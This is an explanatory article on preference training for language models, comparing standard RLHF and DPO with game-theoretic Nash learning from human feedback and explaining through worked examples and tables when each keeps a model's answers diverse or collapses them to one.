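# Preference training as a game: how it can keep a language model's answers diverse, and how it differs from standard reinforcement learning from human feedback

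## What are preference training, games between policies and output diversity?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model so that it produces preferred answers more often. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts these judgements into a numerical score and trains the model to score highly. RLHF often has a side effect: the trained model gives much the same answer every time someone asks the same question. Several research groups have proposed replacing the score with a mathematical game and using the game's equilibrium as the trained model. Some of these games produce a model that gives several different answers to the same question, while others produce one that settles on a single answer, much as RLHF tends to.

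### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model receives a prompt x, such as a question, and returns a response y. It builds the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution π(y | x) over possible responses to any prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Because each response is a random draw from the policy, the model may give different responses to the same question.

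Before preference training begins, developers train the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text and then fine-tune it on example answers, usually from human experts. The result is the reference model, π_ref. Preference training then requires comparisons between responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologizing politely and proposing a new deadline; the other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. An annotator marks the first as better, and the dataset stores the prompt with the winning and losing responses. Annotators sometimes rank a longer list, which developers then split into pairs.

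Such labels, collected from many people, estimate a preference probability, P(y ≻ y′ | x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. A value of 60% could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer y and 40% firmly prefer y′, or that everyone is close to indifferent and chooses y six times in ten. If each annotator labels a pair only once, the data look the same in both cases.

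The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties these probabilities to a reward r, a single number for each response:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give a preference probability of one half, a gap of about 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and these differences add up. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then under the model 69% must prefer A to C. Majority preferences under Bradley-Terry therefore always fall into one consistent order, and disagreement enters only as noise around it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward learning treats conflicting preferences as imperfect readings of a common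 truth, when they may be real differences in values.

RLHF has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, choosing r so that the recorded comparisons become as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E is over responses y drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum, over all responses, of π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It equals zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The coefficient β sets the price of such movement, and together with the rewards it decides how sharply the best policy favours its top answers. Notation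 varies here: Halpern and colleagues write the coefficient as 1/β, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.

### Games between policies

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use preference probabilities directly instead of a reward. In their preference game, two players each choose a policy, which produces a response. A player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response to the opponent's. The two payoffs always sum to one, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the responses are identical, each player gets one half, a convention called fair tie-breaking.

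The table below adapts an example from the same paper. Three responses, X, Y and Z, have Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. Each entry is the payoff to the player who chose that row's response.

| Own response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Z | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

A player who answers Z against an opponent's X earns 0.67, since two thirds of people prefer Z to X, and the opponent earns the remaining third. Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy spreads probability over several responses, and a mixed policy gives positive probability to more than one distinct answer. A player who tosses a coin between Y and Z against an opponent who always answers Y earns the average of 0.50 and 0.18, which is 0.34.

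A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. In the table, both players answering Y is an equilibrium. Each gets 0.50, and a player who switched to X or Z would get 0.10 or 0.18. Mixing answers would not help, because any mixture gets a weighted average of these three values.

In the preference game without a KL penalty, an equilibrium policy provably wins at least half the time against every other policy. The game treats both players alike, so an equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against itself. If a rival policy beat it more than half the time, a player could gain by switching to the rival, which is impossible at an equilibrium. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), uses this property as its definition of an aligned policy. Training towards such an equilibrium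 is called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), after the title of the Munos paper.

Response Y in the table is also a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for a response that a majority prefers to every other response in head-to-head comparisons. When Bradley-Terry rewards fit the preferences exactly and one response has the highest reward, that response is always a Condorcet winner. Real preferences may not produce one, and whether they do strongly affects whether the equilibrium is one answer or a mixture, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains.

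### Two examples: a split and a cycle

Two small cases bring out most of what separates one training method from another.

In the first, a prompt has two good answers. 60% of people prefer A to B, and 40% prefer B to A. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a difficult geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry, reasoning from the figure itself, and 40% use coordinates. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce this split exactly with a reward gap of 0.41. Answer A is the Condorcet winner.

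The second case has three answers and three groups of people of equal size. One group ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. No set of rewards can reproduce this pattern, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, and Munos and colleagues build the same cycle from the scores of three imaginary annotators. These examples are hypothetical, and how often real annotators disagree in this circular way is an empirical question.

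### Three meanings of output diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in content, not just in wording. Papers on preference training measure it in at least three ways, which can give very different results.

One measure of output diversity is the policy's entropy, defined as −Σ π(y) log π(y), where the sum runs over all responses y. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A policy that always gives the same response has zero bits of entropy, and a policy that splits evenly between two responses has one bit. Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, which makes it convenient for proofs.

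Another measure of diversity is the number of distinct answers in a batch of samples. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) draws k responses, sorts them into classes of equivalent answers, and reports the number of classes as distinct_k.

The remaining measure of diversity is the share of users who find what they wanted among several responses. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a model that offers k responses and lets each user pick a favourite. They formalise this as a contest, which the model wins if the user likes one of its k responses at least as much as a rival model's single response. To win with probability f against every rival, the k responses must cover any answer that is the favourite of more than a fraction 1 − f of people. To win 75% of the time, for example, they must cover an answer that 30% of people like best.

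The next table applies all three measures to four policies in the 60/40 example. The figures are simple calculations that assume the split comes from two groups with firm tastes.

| Policy | Entropy over responses (bits) | Distinct answers | Favourite found, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, one wording | 0 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always A, eight equally likely wordings | 3 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
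| A 90%, B 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 58% | 67% | 76% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1 | 2 | 50% | 75% | 97% |

The policy with eight wordings has the highest entropy of the four, but it serves nobody who prefers B. Counting answers gives a 90/10 split and an even split the same score, although someone who asks twice will usually see one answer from the first policy and has an even chance of seeing both from the second. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) addresses this by computing entropy over clusters of responses with the same meaning, which captures both the number of answers and how the samples divide among them.

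The user-based measure also depends heavily on k. With a single sample, the policy that always answers A satisfies the most people. A policy that varies its answers can satisfy more people once there are at least two samples.

### Why wording does not count

Zhang and colleagues treat two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, they call the responses functionally equivalent. Two retellings of a story with the same plot and new character names are equivalent, as are responses that differ only in tone, style or length. They group responses this way because a user who rejects an answer gains little from a paraphrase of it. Halpern and colleagues add a reason that concerns training. The same substantive answer can appear in a sample in many near-identical forms, and the number of forms often reflects how developers sampled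 and filtered responses more than what people like.

Applying the definition takes judgement. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. They used it to test twenty models from 2024 and early 2025, and the Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models among them averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten samples. Those models are old now, but the definition is still in use. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how stored memories affect the diversity of a model's responses, applies it to GPT-5.6-Luna and five other models.

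A small user study suggests how far to trust diversity metrics. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had 22 annotators label 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. Vocabulary overlap correlated with the human labels at between 0.6 and 0.7, and the NoveltyBench classifier at 0.60. Language models acting as judges reached 0.90 or higher when their instructions spelled out what counts as a difference for the type of task. The study used so few prompts that the exact values deserve little weight, but a general-purpose diversity score does seem imprecise.

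Most theorems about preference games concern probabilities over responses, and the mathematics does not distinguish a paraphrase from a new idea. These theorems apply to output diversity only when the responses stand for distinct answers.

### Is diversity desirable?

Cai and Zheng point out that people who type the same prompt may want different content, values or levels of detail, and that a model that always gives the majority's choice fails everyone else in the same way each time. Variety also matters in creative writing and in synthetic training data, where near-copies add little. It can also help with problems that have a single right answer. If the model tries the hard geometry problem ten times with the same technique and that technique does not work, the extra attempts are mostly wasted.

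Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight types, each with its own definition of a useful difference between answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so it needs no variety, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. Answers to a mathematics problem can differ in method but not in result. Jain and colleagues warn that a model pushed towards variety on encyclopedic questions could misrepresent historical events.

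Some researchers do not consider narrowing a defect. They argue that if one answer is best, optimisation should lead the model to produce only that answer. Collapse onto a bad answer is a failure, and collapse early in training can stop the model from discovering better ones, but neither problem applies to a model that has settled on the best response. On this view, the KL penalty mainly helps keep training stable, and anyone who values diversity for its own sake should include it explicitly in the objective. Part of the disagreement is about whether a language model is meant to be a decision-maker, which should choose the best action, or a model of human text, which should preserve the spread of what people write.

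The argument is sound for the question about the largest Spanish-speaking country. In the 60/40 example, it holds if the user sees only one response, because always answering A satisfies the most people, but it fails if the user may ask again. It doesn't apply to the cycle, because for each of the three answers there is another that two thirds of people prefer.

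## Why does standard RLHF narrow a model's answers?

Much of the narrowing comes from the RLHF objective. At the settings developers often use, the objective's exact solution gives almost all its probability to a few responses. The training process and the preference data can narrow the answers further.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]. To find the policy that maximises it, define

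π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*. Applying this theorem to a real model assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one.

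Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same target as standard RLHF. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO uses the rearranged formula to write the reward in terms of the policy, puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry model, and fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons. Z cancels because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so developers don't need a separate reward model.

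GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper later presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, study the optimum by dividing the probability of one response by that of another:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

In the 60/40 example, the reward gap is log 1.5, so the exponential equals 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1 at β = 1, 2.25 to 1 at β = 0.5, and about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. The table shows A's share of the optimal policy for this reference model and for two lopsided ones.

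| β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 95% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 87% |

At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, a user who samples ten responses has only a 16% chance of seeing B, although 40% of people prefer it. In the last column, the reference model gives more probability to the answer with the lower reward. Lowering β in this case shifts the policy from that answer to the one with the higher reward. The switch happens at β ≈ 0.18, and the policy produces both answers often only near that value.

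Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward, which is highest when the model always gives the highest-reward response. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a 51/49 split among annotators is then enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. A small penalty has nearly the same effect. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10^43 times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before RLHF. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

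*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimal policy, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as 10^-43, and a response that unlikely will never turn up in practice.

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 for every β, so the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a common good answer 57% of the time, a rare good answer 3% of the time, and bad answers the remaining 40%. As β falls, the bad answers disappear and the good ones approach 95% and 5%. The rare answer gains probability but stays nineteen times rarer than the common one, even though their rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this is the standard situation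 in training on mathematics, where an automatic checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1 and every incorrect one 0. Lowering the penalty therefore cannot make an unusual correct proof more likely relative to a familiar one.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues start from the distribution they think a trained model should have when the answer is a matter of opinion or taste. They call a policy preference matching if it gives each response the probability

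π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)).

With two answers, this reproduces the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities, so the 60/40 example yields A 60% of the time and B 40%. The RLHF formula gives the same distribution when β = 1 and the reference model is uniform over responses, but no real language model is uniform. The first row of the table shows how far a lopsided reference model can move the result from 60%, even with a perfect reward. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

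They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model almost completely ignores a minority preference. If the reference model favours B over A by 1,000 to 1, then at β = 1 the trained policy picks A about 0.15% of the time when choosing between the two, even though most people prefer A. To see whether such ratios occur, they sampled pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were spread much more evenly.

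This measurement reveals less about the content of a model's answers than the term suggests. Xiao and colleagues suspect that response length partly explains the extreme ratios. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one. But a long answer can be worded in many more ways, and together those wordings may have a substantial probability. A model can therefore give one string a far higher probability than another and still produce the answers they express about equally often.

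To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues look for a regulariser R(π(y)), a term added to the reward, that makes the preference-matching policy optimal. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero at that policy leads to the differential equation

π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

The left side equals the second derivative of πR(π), plus 1/π. Integrating twice gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants do not affect which policy is best, because the average of C₁ + C₂/π over a policy's responses is the same for every policy. This leaves −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy. They prove that, among regularisers that depend only on the policy's probability for a response, exactly those of the form −log π + C₁ + C₂/π produce preference matching. The proof requires the same idealised model and training as the RLHF formula. A later section covers an impossibility result for preference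 matching in preference games.

Rewarding entropy over all possible strings works poorly in practice, because nearly all strings are gibberish and a reward model's training data includes little of it. OPT-1.3B trained this way stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold α, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

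In tests on a public dataset with 112,000 training comparisons, this conditional version brought the trained policy's relative probabilities for pairs of sampled responses closer to the reward model's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (41%).

The policy moved closer to its target, but the evidence for more diverse answers is weak. In the Llama run with the 1.57 result, measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and it was lower than under standard RLHF in all nine settings reported for that model. Average length rose from 108 to 254. Neither figure measures the number of distinct answers. The entropy values also look like averages per token, and if so, the longer responses may have had more entropy in total.

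### Narrowing during training

In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the optimal policy, the two numbers should keep the ratio they had in the reference model. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one number. Usually it was 1, which the reference model already favoured, but some runs settled on 2. The optimal policy cannot explain those runs, so something in the training process must also have pushed the model towards a single answer.

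Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a feedback loop. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and improves its average reward by small, exact gradient steps. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, the difference between its reward and the current average. They prove that the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

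d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

A policy-gradient update changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and earn a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has a probability of 0.2 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but their logits rise in proportion to 0.10 and 0.06. The more common correct answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward.

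Sinha and colleagues' theorem does not establish their conclusion that collapse is inevitable under this objective, whatever the regularisation. The equation covers only the reward term, and a KL penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference model. The feedback also weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero. In the example, once the wrong answer falls to 2%, the gap between the pushes is about 0.005 instead of 0.04. The theorem does show how training can drift away from the reference ratio before it reaches the optimum, and real runs usually stop before then.

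Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the multiplier, so the learner settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They built it into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles with many valid solutions, they measured the share of valid solutions that appeared in samples.

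| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large but depend on the settings. In the causal task, the best of fifteen combinations of group size and clipping threshold reached 43.9%, while groups of four reached only 17.6%.

The method would also need changes before it could learn from human preferences. Adding the same constant to every Bradley-Terry reward leaves the preferences unchanged, but it changes probabilities that are proportional to reward. In the 60/40 example, the model would give A every time with rewards of 0.41 and 0, but only 51% of the time with rewards of 10.41 and 10. Using exp(r) as the reward would fix this and lead back to preference matching. Counting outcomes is also difficult in open-ended writing, because every response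 in a group is likely to be a different string. All of them would then get the same correction unless something first clusters them by meaning.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. They argue that reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which heavily penalises a model for giving responses that are unlikely under the target π* but tolerates leaving out some likely ones. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters only if the model cannot represent the target. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the same π* in either direction, so if π* is narrow, the model will be too.

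Real models are limited in the distributions they can represent, so both explanations may apply. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case in which no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target. Suppose that only two policies are available. The broad one is correct 97% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the reference model, and the narrow one is correct 99% of the time with a divergence of 2. At β = 0.1, the broad policy scores higher on the objective, 0.92 against 0.79. At β = 0.01, the narrow policy scores higher, 0.970 against 0.965, because a gain of two percentage points in accuracy now outweighs a large loss of variety.

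The penalty in the training code may also differ from the one in the formula. Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the usual way of adding this estimate in GRPO produces biased gradients, so training does not optimise the intended objective. In another variant, the gradient of the penalty averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. They measured accuracy and training stability, so their results don't show how much these errors reduce diversity. For a real model, the closed-form optimum is more useful for understanding the direction of training than for predicting where it ends.

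### Measurements on trained models

Researchers noticed the loss of variety early. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Kirk and colleagues (2024) and Murthy and colleagues (2025) for evidence that preference training makes a model's responses less diverse in meaning. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models answering opinion questions often gave more than 99% of their probability to the dominant view. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) found that gpt-3.5-turbo, an early chat model, was poor at taking on different narrators' voices, and suggested that the older GPT-2 and GPT-3 might represent different groups of people more accurately.

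Later studies examine which stage of training narrows the answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu that found little loss of diversity after fine-tuning on example answers and a clear drop after DPO. After preference training, repeated samples fell into a single cluster of meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Some of that agreement is desirable, because many of these questions have a single correct answer.

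Random choice is a cleaner test because variety is the whole task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a choice among equally likely options, chat models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favourite's lead in log-probability exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2, which flattens the distribution, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper linked the effect to post-training by comparing the chat models with their base models, which had not gone through that stage.

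*Sample What You Say* (2026), from the same line of work, reports that the collapse grows at every stage of post-training and that the models can describe the correct distribution when asked. The first result seems to conflict with Liu's finding that fine-tuning on examples preserves diversity. But the two studies used different tasks, and a model may well lose the ability to choose at random before its answers to ordinary questions converge. Either way, preference training is probably not the only cause.

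The size of the effect also varies with the task. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on user prompts, then tested it on creative questions. Ordinary reward training barely changed the average number of functionally distinct answers, which went from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with a similar algorithm. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity of meaning, measured from numerical representations of the text, fell more noticeably, from 0.220 to about 0.193, while the variety of word sequences increased. GX-Chen and colleagues also adjusted the reward so that good answers would be equally probable at the optimum. A later section compares this method with other diversity-aware methods.

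Researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, to evaluate models on mathematical and other checkable problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in which reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for larger k, so extra attempts become less useful. Such training uses an automatic checker instead of human preferences, so this pattern supports the general argument about reward maximisation more than any claim about annotators.

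Different models can also converge on similar answers to open-ended questions, according to research cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Switching models may then do little for a user who wants a different idea. Some common choices do vary between models, though. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, often names characters Elara, while several other models use Elias more often.

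### A preference for typical text

The narrowing may begin with the annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it partly to the preference data, because people tend to prefer familiar text even when a less familiar answer is equally good. It calls this tendency typicality bias. A reward model trained on these annotators' comparisons learns to score typical responses higher than equally good but less typical ones.

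Even a slight bias toward typical text in annotators' ratings can greatly narrow a model's answers. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives them 80% and 20% of the time. If the reward reflected quality alone, RLHF would preserve that split at any β. But if annotators also add a small bonus of 0.1 · log π_ref(y) to each response, more typical text scores higher, and the optimal policy raises the reference odds to the power 1 + 0.1/β. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the common answer's share rises to 94%. At β = 0.01, the odds exceed four million to one. The size of the bonus is assumed here, and its real size would have to be measured.

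The choice of responses shown to annotators can also skew the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared responses that reflected different cultural values. The answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct overwhelmingly emphasised self-expression, so annotators had few chances to choose anything else, and the recorded preferences tilted in that direction. Training examples can also narrow a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

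Biased data and a narrow objective need different fixes. Preference matching would reproduce a reward model's bias towards typical text. Even with balanced comparisons, a low β would still turn a 60% majority into 98% of the answers. A preference game takes its payoffs from the same kind of human comparisons, so any bias in them carries over.

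## When does the two-player preference game keep several answers, and when does it collapse to one?

NLHF aims for an equilibrium of the preference game, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Munos and colleagues write this policy as

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π against π′. The inner minimum finds the rival that does best against π, and the outer maximum finds the policy whose worst matchup is least bad. Because the game treats both players alike, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that a policy with this guarantee always exists. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call such a policy a Minimax Winner. Practical versions add a KL penalty, which a later section covers. The results below are for the game without one.

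Developers fit a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. It doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption and can represent any pattern of majorities, including a cycle.

RLHF has to fit a reward even when no reward matches the majority preferences. Halpern and colleagues review a theorem showing that an idealised reward model, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, then ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses that developers chose for comparison. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score. Changing the comparison set can therefore change which response has the highest reward. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is much less sensitive to this choice, because it takes both responses as input and does not have to give each one a separate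 score.

### Solving the cycle

Munos and colleagues compare the two methods on a cycle in which each group of people has a firm opinion about only one pair of answers. The first group prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. On the other pairs, people choose at random. If the groups are equal in size, A beats B with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and B beats C and C beats A with the same probability. These are the same majorities as in the cycle from the first section.

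Now let the first group shrink to 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two grow to 1/3 + ε/2 each. The preference probabilities become

P(A ≻ B) = 2/3 − ε/2, P(B ≻ C) = 2/3 + ε/4, P(C ≻ A) = 2/3 + ε/4.

Suppose the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. It must win exactly half the time against each answer it uses. At equilibrium it wins at least half the time against every answer, so if it won more than half the time against one it uses, its win rate against itself would exceed one half, which is impossible.

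Consider an opponent who always answers A. The policy's own A responses tie, its B responses fall short of one half by 1/6 − ε/2, and its C responses exceed one half by 1/6 + ε/4. These must cancel, and the same reasoning applies to opponents who always answer B or C:

- against A: b(1/6 − ε/2) = c(1/6 + ε/4)
- against B: a(1/6 − ε/2) = c(1/6 + ε/4)
- against C: b(1/6 + ε/4) = a(1/6 + ε/4)

The last equation gives a = b. Combining this with either of the others and a + b + c = 1 gives

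a = b = 1/3 + ε/2 and c = 1/3 − ε.

The table compares this equilibrium with reward maximisation for three sets of group sizes. The reward column applies when there is no KL penalty and every pair is compared equally often.

| Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Prefer C to A | Reward maximisation | Equilibrium (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Always A | 30% / 30% / 40% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Three-way tie | 33.3% each |
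| 30% | 35% | 35% | Always B | 35% / 35% / 30% |

When the first group falls below a third of the population, the reward-maximising policy switches abruptly from A to B. The equilibrium probabilities shift by a few percentage points, and all three answers remain. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium fits the diversity of people's preferences better than the RLHF solution does.

It does cover more answers, but their shares don't follow the sizes of the groups. In the first row, the largest group's only firm preference is for A, yet C is the most common answer. Each answer's share depends on the margin between the other two. C appears most often because A beats B by the widest margin, which makes C more useful, since C beats A.

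Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this contrast by training Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name its favourite colour from red, green and blue. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population, then trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, an algorithm from Swamy and colleagues that aims for the equilibrium. When the preferences were cyclic, the self-play model gave each colour about 33% of the time, while the RLHF model always gave the same one. Swamy and colleagues report a similar result in simulated control tasks, where training on a reward model always led to a deterministic policy. Both experiments used artificial preferences, so they show that training can reach a mixed equilibrium, but not that real annotators' preferences would lead to one.

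### Solving the 60/40 split

The result is very different when 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. Suppose the opponent always answers A. A policy that answers A with probability p then wins with probability

0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.1p.

The policy's win rate is highest when it always answers A (p = 1), where it equals one half. A policy that divides its answers evenly wins 45% of the time against the opponent, and one that matches the population's 60/40 split wins 46%. The only equilibrium is for both players to answer A every time. A majority of 50.1% for A would give the same result, because if A has any advantage, answering B lowers a player's win rate.

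RLHF without a penalty also answers A every time here. But with more options, the two methods can collapse to different answers. In another experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 60% of the imaginary population ranked the colours blue, red, green, and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. The self-play model almost always answered blue, while the RLHF model almost always answered red.

Blue beats each of the other colours with 60% of the vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red has a higher average win rate, 70% to blue's 60%, because it gets 40% against blue and 100% against green. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue. In this test, the game's answer was more defensible than the RLHF model's but no more varied.

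### When a single answer is an equilibrium

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves a general rule for cases where no two responses split the population exactly in half. The game has an equilibrium in which each player always gives one response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and always giving that winner is then the only equilibrium.

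One direction of the proof follows from the definition. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner ties with itself and beats every other policy, so when both players use it, neither can gain by switching. Any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to this policy, so it can't be an equilibrium.

Conversely, suppose there is an equilibrium in which each player always gives one response. If the two responses differed, one player would win less than half the time and could do better by copying the other, so both players must give the same response. If a majority preferred some other response, either player could gain by switching to it. Since there are no ties, the shared response must beat every other, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

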